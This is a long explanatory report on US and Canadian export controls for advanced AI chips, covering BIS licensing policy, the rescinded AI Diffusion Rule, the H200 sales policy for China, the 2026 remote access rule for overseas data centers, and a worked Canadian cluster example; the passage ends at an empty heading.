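An exporter that doesn't qualify for a license exception must apply to BIS for a license. BIS presumes it will deny most sales to countries in the arms-embargo group, Country Group D:5, and to companies based there. Under the policy it adopted in 2023, BIS presumed approval for D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, unless the buyer's parent was in Macau or D:5. Even a likely approval takes time, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

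### The 2024 data center authorization and the AI Diffusion Rule

A data center operator in Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia who buys chips in stages may need a new license for each order. BIS offered an alternative in October 2024, when it opened its validated end user program to data centers. BIS examines a foreign site once and then lets suppliers ship to it without individual licenses. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and computer security, and agree to inspections and regular reporting. Sites in countries under arms embargoes could not apply. BIS can also withdraw the status, as it did at the end of 2025 for three facilities in China that were in the older part of the program.

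The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied this idea worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that exporting advanced chips carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when they went to a vetted company in an allied country. It also accepted that American AI developers might need large clusters abroad, and that much of the benefit of AI would be lost if foreign companies could not get chips. So the rule required a license for exports to every country, but relaxed the requirement depending on how much the government trusted the country and the company.

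Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies and partners, including Canada, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could receive chips under an exception. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where BIS presumed denial. Tier 2 included all other countries, such as India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. BIS presumed approval for a Tier 2 country until the country had used up its national allocation, after which BIS would refuse.

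The main limits, converted at the H100's TPP of 15,832, were these:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| National allocation for a Tier 2 country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| A company with a national authorization, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

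Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the national allocation, so the rule would rarely have affected a university or a hospital. Large operators could apply for one of two company authorizations, which replaced the single data center status of 2024. The national authorization was open to companies from Tier 1 and Tier 2 and had the numerical limit in the table. The universal authorization was only for companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country. A company with this authorization could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and at most 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 of them in India.

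If one operator had put a country's full allocation of 49,900 H100s into one cluster and run it at 40 percent of peak speed, it could have reached the rule's own threshold for controlled model weights, 10²⁶ operations, in about two months. But the country's companies, universities and government agencies would have had to share the allocation, which covered three years. During those years, American companies planned clusters several times as large.

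Companies were to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The diplomatic complaint was fair. The tiers divided the European Union, and Poland, a NATO member, had the same formal status as countries with no US alliance. Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries remained a problem, however, and eighteen months later BIS required licenses for shipments to five former Tier 2 countries for similar reasons. The new requirement does not cover India, Poland or Switzerland and sets no national quotas.

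### Eighteen months of an unenforced rule

BIS ended enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release, but the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. In early 2026, the code therefore still listed a license requirement for an H100 bound for Brazil, even though BIS was not enforcing it.

At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined whether Commerce's press release complied with the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for striking it down. Commerce argued that the press release only announced the start of a process and explained how it would use its enforcement discretion.

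GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission could not be reviewed because it was not yet final. But GAO concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. An agency may decide which violations to pursue first, but Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone, with no further step to follow, and that suspended every exporter's duties. Commerce's own statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" supported GAO's conclusion.

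GAO cannot cancel an agency's decision, and BIS continued as before. The opinion mainly confirmed that exporters were in an awkward legal position, because the AI Diffusion Rule remained in force on paper, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Pillsbury also cited General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. A company that maintained servers in Brazil could in theory have been prosecuted along with the company that shipped them. Prosecution was unlikely, since exporters could answer that they had relied on BIS's own announcement.

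Confusion over what BIS still enforced was probably a bigger practical problem. According to Baker McKenzie, the May 2026 guidance meant BIS would not enforce the license requirement for sales outside D:5 and Macau, provided the buyer had no parent company in either. On that reading, BIS would not have enforced it for a sale to a Vietnamese company without such a parent. But in July, BIS wrote in the preamble to the UAE rule that it was also enforcing the requirement for D:1, which includes Vietnam, and D:4. The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty by removing the worldwide requirement and writing the country groups back into the regulations.

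### Using Huawei's Ascend chips

On the day BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on chips that Chinese companies design. The agency named three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that anyone who used them without authorization risked breaking US law.

BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend chips are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. Huawei is on the Entity List, so a foundry needs a license to make these chips for it. BIS also presumes that the foundries had no license, so it treats making the chips as a violation. General Prohibition 10 then covers everyone who knowingly deals with the chips, including a data center in Malaysia that has never bought anything from an American company. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test or analyze it.

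BIS at first said in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about risk, and Miller & Chevalier also describe the guidance as flagging potential violations. BIS can do little about a company in Shenzhen that runs its models on Ascend chips. It has more influence over a cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that also wants to buy from Nvidia, because it can refuse that company licenses or put it on the Entity List. This threat is one answer to the objection that strict controls drive foreign buyers to Huawei, but it works only as long as those buyers need American chips more than Chinese ones.

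### Chips for China, from the H20 to the H200

US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. BIS stopped the sales in April. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and AMD received a similar assurance for its MI308. In August President Trump confirmed that the two companies would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

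Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register turned the permission to sell into a licensing policy. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 and the older H100 qualify for this review, but the B200 does not.

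The volume limit for each chip is half the aggregate TPP that the exporter has shipped of that chip to customers in the United States since its launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for American use, it could send 500,000 to China. Their aggregate TPP would be about 7.9 billion, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to Poland for three years. H100s have a separate limit, so exporting them would not reduce the number of H200s Nvidia could send.

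An applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must explain how it will keep military users from using the chips, including by renting them remotely. The application must list remote customers from China and seven other countries, among them Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

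The American laboratory that tests each shipment selects its own sample. It must have no financial interest in the sale and no Chinese parent company. It does not check what the buyer does with the chips.

The government collects the 25 percent payment through a tariff, which is separate from the BIS rule. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications, so a direct charge could have been challenged in court. Instead, on January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centers. The law firm Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* covers both the tariffs and the new export policy, which work together. H200s sent straight from the factory in Taiwan still face a presumption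 of denial, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff.

Oddly, the policy makes it harder for a Chinese company to get H200s for a data center abroad than for one in China. BIS considers a Beijing company's application on its merits if the chips are for a data center in Shanghai, but applies a presumption of denial if they are for the company's data center in Frankfurt.

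### What BIS licensed and what companies delivered

The law keeps individual license applications confidential, so most of what the public knows comes from the chip companies' financial reports. BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year under the January 2026 policy, but a single application can cover many thousands of chips.

Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the license requirement stopped sales. The government later relented and granted licenses for some Chinese customers, but H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October were only about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. AMD did better, selling about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025.

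Nvidia reported in late February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200 chips for customers in China. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In the first weeks of the new policy, deliveries depended more on China's decision than on US approval.

### Arguments for and against the sales

Supporters of the sales, most prominently Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will learn to use Huawei's. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching is slow and expensive. A ban therefore gives Huawei revenue and thousands of engineers with a reason to improve its software. Opponents reply that China's government wants Huawei to have those customers anyway and can discourage imports whenever it likes, as it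 did with the H20.

Huang's argument also assumes that each H200 replaces a Chinese chip. If Huawei already sells every processor it can get made, each H200 adds to Chinese developers' computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The argument gets stronger as Chinese factories catch up with demand, because only then can American sales take customers away from Huawei.

Another argument for the policy is that the H200 is no longer the best chip. It has about 11 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's Rubin, but that figure overstates the gap because much of Rubin's TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the H200 has 44 percent of the B200's TPP. A company that can afford the electricity could make up most of that difference by buying a little more than twice as many chips. The H200 also has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which BIS had judged nine months earlier to be too risky to sell without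 a license.

BIS says its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That is a much weaker aim than keeping China as far behind as possible. Someone who thinks the United States only needs to stay ahead can accept the 50 percent limit. But the limit rises with every H200 that Nvidia sells in the United States, so it is not acceptable to someone who worries about what the Chinese military could do with a given amount of computing power.

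The conditions do more to protect American customers than to control what happens in China. BIS can check Nvidia's order books and delivery times. The certification names foundry capacity but not high-bandwidth memory, which has also been scarce. If a memory shortage delayed American orders, though, the exporter would still be breaking its promise on delays. End use is much harder to check, because BIS relies on a description of the buyer's screening procedures and its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site. Even an honest civilian buyer may free up other chips for military work when its H200s arrive.

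The government's 25 percent cut gives taxpayers a share of the profit but does not reduce the risk. It may even make licensing decisions worse, because the government now earns money only when BIS approves a sale.

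## Renting computing power to customers from restricted countries

For four years after the chip controls began, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them from a data center in Malaysia or Japan without anyone needing a license. The remote access rule of November 2026 ended that for large rentals outside the United States. The rule does not cover smaller rentals, or any rentals from data centers in the United States.

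### Why rental fell outside the rules

In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion on how its rules apply to grid and cloud computing. It concluded that a company supplying computing capacity over a network exports nothing, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

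Under this reading, after October 2022 a Malaysian data center could not sell its H100s to ByteDance but could let ByteDance use them around the clock. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) describes how Chinese companies came to dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia.

Cloud companies did face some limits. Separate rules restrict what Americans may do to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, even if no item changes hands. BIS relied on these rules in a policy statement of May 13, 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that a supplier may need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier knows that the company will use them to train AI models for a customer headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, and that the models will serve a weapons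 program or military intelligence. The warning also covered cloud companies that already had the chips and Americans who helped with the training.

A supplier who knew only that a Chinese company wanted to train a chatbot therefore had no reason to apply for a license. Few customers would tell a cloud provider that a model was meant for military intelligence, so the statement probably affected few rentals. It also did not address running models after training.

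### The data center provisions

The press release for the remote access rule credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The test is knowledge at the time of the transaction. A distributor selling 5,000 H100s to a Japanese operator needs no license if the operator has only Japanese customers, but needs one if the operator has just announced a large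 contract with Alibaba.

The provisions cover chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. They don't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or chips below the 3A090 thresholds, such as the H20, so they don't limit how many H20s an operator can rent out.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so a Chinese company may find it easier to rent chips than to buy them. For example, BIS presumes it will refuse a license for H100s going to a Chinese company's own data center in Frankfurt, but if the company wants to rent the same chips from a German operator, BIS will consider the operator's application on its merits.

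The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered customers from the rest.

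The license requirement can also arise long after a sale. For example, a Thai operator might buy chips to serve local banks, then lose those customers and sign a Chinese AI company instead. The rule treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it supplies more than the limit, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

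The operator also cannot rely on a server's low American content, because the rule removes the *de minimis* exemption for anyone who knows that a covered chip in the server is going to a prohibited use.

An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video comes next on a social media app. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations, but it does not cover the company's chatbots or video generators.

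Operators that were already above the limit when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, BIS wrote, they will "face future export restrictions". This is a strange penalty for breaking a license requirement, possibly chosen because an operator that keeps serving the same customer on the same chips makes no new export and changes no use, and so does nothing that requires a license. BIS can still deny that operator more chips. For an ordinary violation, such as an unlicensed change of use, the Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474. The statute also allows a penalty of twice the value of the transaction, which for a thousand H100s would be many times higher.

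### Controlling the chips and controlling access

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and some power over what Americans do to support weapons programs and military intelligence. It does not mention remote access, so the rule restricts the movement and use of the chips that make the rental possible, rather than the rental itself. This is called an end-use control, a method BIS has long used for goods that might end up in missiles. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of an article by the chip research firm of that name, wrongly describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, though the practical effect is similar for a large data center in Malaysia. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

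The end-use control does not apply if a Chinese company rents 10,000 B200s in a Virginia data center that got them from an American distributor. The chips have not left the country, and their delivery was not an in-country transfer, which by definition takes place within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

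One reason to treat American data centers differently is that the government can inspect them, subpoena their operators and order them to disconnect a customer. It cannot easily do any of this in Johor, Malaysia. But the chips' location makes little difference if the concern is what a Chinese lab does with a given amount of computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress were also trying to put several export control measures into the annual defense bill.

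The act would restrict rentals only if BIS wrote another rule. That rule could require a license for access to the chips wherever they are, whether or not anyone has shipped them or changed their use. It would also give BIS a stronger legal basis for regulating rentals abroad, where the agency currently has to argue that renting chips to a new customer amounts to transferring them.

### The limit in hardware

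The limit of 12 million applies to the chips' combined TPP, so the number of chips it allows depends on the chip model. These figures use each chip's TPP from the manufacturer's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
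| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

Together, 758 H100s come to 12,000,656 TPP, almost exactly 12 million. As a rough check, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs. At that rate, 12 million TPP is about 760 GPUs.

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, called the GB200 NVL72. These chips run slightly faster than the standard B200, with a TPP of 40,000 each, or 2.88 million per rack. The limit is therefore about 4.2 racks, so an operator could rent four whole racks to a Chinese customer without a license but would need one to rent five.

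The limit applies to the computing power a data center supplies to covered customers, not to its total capacity. In Nvidia's own servers, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt before cooling, while new AI data centers often draw a hundred megawatts or more. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and writes that it covers almost any AI data center, which is true if total capacity is counted. But a 100-megawatt site with no covered customers needs no license under these provisions, and one that gives them half a percent of its capacity probably doesn't either.

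### The limit in training time

An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 758 of them deliver

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that speed, a training run would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Rule set for model weights. No company would attempt this, because the chips would be obsolete long before training finished.

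Many useful models need far less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same 758 chips could complete in about 127 days, or four months. But DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on H800s, which match the H100 at AI arithmetic, and 758 chips would need almost five months to work that many hours.

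So a customer just under the limit could not train a 2026 frontier model in any reasonable time, but it could repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run if it were willing to wait. This would be harder than the calculation suggests, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before the final run, and a lab that waits five months for each result learns slowly. But developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computation, so a fixed limit allows a better model every year.

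TPP is a rate, so the limit also doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit, but gets about 3,000 times as much computation as a company that goes over it by renting 2,000 for an hour.

For 16-bit training, the limit has become stricter with newer chips. The limit is 334 B200s but only 201 B300s, although the B300 is hardly faster at 16 bits. A customer with 201 B300s would need about seven months for a training run the size of V3's.

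Running a finished model takes fewer chips, but a popular service can still exceed the limit. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that its models, including its newly famous chatbot, ran on about 1,800 H800s on average over one day, 2.4 times the limit. A Chinese start-up with a few million users could probably stay below it.

### What an operator must find out about customers

BIS expects data centers to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including a search for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or Country Group D:5. This is broader than the license requirement, which depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. If Tencent holds 10 percent of a Singaporean game studio, that stake does not by itself make the studio a covered customer, but the data center operator is still supposed to know about it and ask whether it comes with control.

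A cloud company can learn little from a registration certificate about where a customer is really based. A start-up may be registered in Singapore while its founders, engineers and main investors are in Beijing. Mondaq advises companies to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before any shipment. A cloud company also needs to repeat the check during the contract, since a Chinese group can buy the customer partway through.

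The rule covers indirect access, so the operator must also consider who might use the chips besides the customer that signs the contract. A broker in Singapore could rent 2,000 H100s and give an AI lab in Shanghai access to them. US officials' suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, have made such intermediaries an obvious concern. The operator would want to know whether the customer may resell its capacity, and to whom.

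A tenant that claims the recommender exception could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Cloud companies generally avoid looking at customers' data, and many customers encrypt it, but an operator can still see how many chips a job uses, how long it runs and how heavily the chips communicate. These signs can reveal a large training run, though they are less useful for distinguishing a large recommender model from a language model of the same size.

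Even before the rule, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described data centers and their customers as on the front lines of national security law. BIS had already imposed similar duties on Chinese companies that receive H200s, which must screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register. The new rule extends such checks to operators that may never have dealt with BIS and have no American employees.

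The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face consequences such as import restrictions and new chip licensing requirements.

### Disputed points

Morrison Foerster highlights the limit and how operators must add up capacity as subjects for public comments, which BIS accepts until January 19, 2027. It is unclear whether operators should count customers separately. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data center, each gets about 3.2 million TPP and together they get 32 million. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule but to "an entity" in the background section, so a cautious operator will count the customers' combined capacity until BIS settles the question.

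The definition of linked data centers could matter even more, because large cloud companies routinely copy data and move work between sites on different continents. On a broad reading, such a company's whole foreign network is one linked data center, and the company may supply Chinese customers with only 12 million TPP across that network without a license. It is also unclear how the limit applies if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, who may not know about each other, and connects the chips itself.

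The dispute over past deployments is about what was legal before November 19. Wiley writes that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers. Part of the difficulty may be the wording of the May 31, 2026 guidance, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that the headquarters test applies to chips that are "for" entities based in Macau or Country Group D:5. Chips in a Malaysian-owned data center built for a single Chinese tenant could arguably fit that description. But the tenant never owned the chips, and the operator could cite advisory opinions going back to 2009.

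The same guidance allowed bona fide operators to keep using chips they already had. It also highlighted the procedure for voluntarily reporting their own violations, which may signal more enforcement, according to Mondaq. An operator that stops serving Chinese customers in February may still have to decide whether to report what it did in 2025.

Companies also disagree with BIS, or may soon, about whether the rule covers running models as well as training them. BIS says it aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, but elsewhere in the rule it refers to the "training or running" of models. The license requirement makes no exception for running them, so it would still apply if ByteDance used a Malaysian data center to answer questions from users in Indonesia, because the data center would be supplying ByteDance.

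A harder case is a Singaporean company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips and sells the model's answers to a business in Shenzhen. The more natural reading is that the business does not have "indirect access" to computing power, because it buys only answers and cannot use the chips for anything else. Otherwise, AI services everywhere would have to count the chips used to serve their Chinese accounts. When the government wanted to cut off access to particular models in June 2026, it issued a separate order to Anthropic.

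### Early effects on the cloud market

Suppliers and data center operators reacted within days. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in the region they could not deliver servers already on order, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

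Banks also became cautious. By November 25, four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion had run into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). The loans are for data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Lenders increasingly want to see a US export license before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). A borrower may therefore have to wait for BIS, which has been slow with licenses, before it can pay for the chips.

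SemiAnalysis put the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total does not separate delayed projects from cancelled ones, but a delayed project can still go ahead once its operator gets a license or finds a tenant from another country. Bloomberg had found no cancelled deals in late November.

It is also too early to say how much of this the data center provisions caused. The license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil began on the same day and could have stopped the server shipments on its own. Operators' rush to sell chips is better evidence of the provisions' effect, since it involves chips they already have and tenants they can no longer easily serve. Japan would be a clearer test, because a Japanese operator needs no license to buy chips unless it plans to rent too many of them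 to covered customers.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. The limit would encourage that split. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, which no operator outside the United States can now rent to a Chinese lab without a license. Users' requests to a finished model are independent of each other, so a company can spread them over several unlinked data centers and stay below 12 million TPP at each.

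## Bringing a large GPU cluster into Canada

Suppose a Canadian-owned company orders 10,000 Nvidia B200s for a data center in Quebec. They arrive in 1,250 eight-chip servers and have a combined TPP of 10,000 × 36,000 = 360 million. In December 2026 the company needs neither a US license nor a Canadian import permit to bring them in, and no US rule limits the size of a cluster in Canada.

Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, this cluster could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about four days. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in a little over four months.

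### Why the shipment needs no US license

The B200 falls under 3A090.a and the servers under 4A090 or a related .z entry, so the EAR applies. But Canada is in none of the country groups that trigger a license requirement (D:1, D:4 and D:5), and it isn't one of the five countries added in November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement formally covered Canada until November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it. The buyer could still trigger a license requirement, but in this example it has a Canadian parent, no military customers and no plan to rent many chips to Chinese companies.

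The seller has to check this. It will probably ask for an ownership chart and a description of the expected tenants.

The same servers shipped to the same building would need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent were based in Beijing, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. This would be true even if the subsidiary was incorporated in Canada and employed only Canadians.

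Assembly in Taiwan or Mexico would not change the result. The foreign direct product rule would still make the servers subject to the EAR, so the company shipping them to Canada would have to check whether it needs a license, even if it had no American staff. The chips must first reach the assembler, but neither Taiwan nor Mexico is a destination that requires a license. Malaysia is, so chips going to a factory there would need a license or an exception, although the finished servers could then go to Canada without a license.

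An American owner would not need a license either. The exemption for companies headquartered in the US has no effect in Canada, because the license requirement does not apply there.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated Canada

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have allowed the shipment. It was meant to give trusted destinations access to the large clusters needed to train advanced models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Canada was in Tier 1, so a Canadian company could have used a license exception, with no limit on the number of chips it installed in Canada.

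For a company from a Tier 2 country, the same order would have been about 13 times the annual allowance for small orders. In Poland, it would have used up 46 percent of the three-year national allocation.

The Canadian company would have faced a limit only when it expanded abroad. With a universal authorization, it could have kept up to a quarter of its computing power outside Tier 1. Starting from 10,000 B200s in Canada, it could have added about 3,300 outside Tier 1, with no more than about 930 in any one Tier 2 country. Those ratios no longer apply, and the company can now build a cluster of any size in India or Poland, but it needs a license for Brazil or Malaysia.

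### Canadian import permits

Canada's Import Control List, established under the Export and Import Permits Act, covers goods such as farm products, steel, aluminum and firearms. It does not cover AI chips, so the servers go through customs like any other computers. The cabinet can amend the list by order, as it did for steel and aluminum in Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List (2026-3)* (2026), so a buyer should check it again before a large shipment.

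### Canadian export permits

The Export Control List matters once the company wants to send chips out of Canada. People are most likely to misread Item 5506, because the government described some of its 2024 additions as controls on advanced semiconductors. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024) added quantum computers with at least 34 qubits, chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, and certain etching machines and electron microscopes. It also added the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2025) added masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, cryogenic equipment and metal 3D printers.

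A B200 is none of these things. AMD's MI455X does use gate-all-around transistors, but it also falls outside the 2024 entry, which covers the know-how for developing and producing such chips, not the chips themselves.

Item 5400 covers goods of US origin that no other entry covers. Global Affairs Canada's *United States Origin Goods and Technologies* explains that exporters need an individual permit for Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria and any country on Canada's Area Control List. For other destinations, they can rely on the Government of Canada's *General Export Permit No. 12* (1997), which lets anyone export such goods without a separate application. China is not on the Area Control List, so the barrier to a sale to Shanghai is mainly US law rather than item 5400.

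A loose B200 chip is also probably not a US-origin good for Canadian purposes, even though Nvidia designed it in California and the EAR covers it. Under older guidance from Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, an item loses US-origin status if processing outside the United States substantially changes its value, form or use, and TSMC makes the B200 in Taiwan. It is less clear whether a server that a factory in Texas builds around eight of these chips is of US origin.

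A complete B200 server probably needs a permit for a different reason, its computing speed. Group 1 of Canada's *Export Control List* covers goods that Canada agreed to control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. One entry covers computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of speed at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for simulations. Eight B200s perform about 296 trillion such operations per second. The formula multiplies this by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the type of processor, so the server scores at least about 89. By that calculation, the company needs a Canadian permit to send it anywhere except the United States.

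Newer AI hardware is less likely to exceed the limit in the same test. Nvidia cut the 64-bit speed of the B300 so sharply that a server with eight of them falls far below the limit, even though it is better at AI work than older servers.

### Canada's proposed control on AI chips

In April 2026 the Canadian government proposed to control AI chips directly. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026) would add chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more to item 5506, along with any computer that contains one. The order uses the EAR's formula for TPP, but its threshold is higher than the US limit of 4,800 and it has no performance density test, so it would not cover the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992. It also has no exemption for gaming cards, so it would cover a gaming PC with an RTX 5090.

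As of June 14, 2026, the proposal was not yet law, and the published list had last been amended in April 2025. A final order would take effect 30 days after it appears in Part II of the *Canada Gazette*, so anyone about to ship GPUs out of Canada should check there first.

Once the order is in force, exporters will need a permit for every destination except the United States. No general permit exists for item 5506, and the government's export handbook does not provide for multi-destination permits for it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada updates guide to export controls and proposes expanded export controls*. The government aims to decide simple cases within 10 business days and cases that need wider consultation within 40. It typically denies fewer than 1 percent of applications.

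The government expects only 15 new applications in the first year and 22 in the tenth. It reasoned that most of the newly listed items, including advanced processors, are not made or used in Canada. That seems inconsistent with the AI data centers already running there. One operator selling a few thousand retired GPUs to a dozen foreign buyers could account for most of the first year's estimate.

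### Renting part of the cluster to a Chinese company

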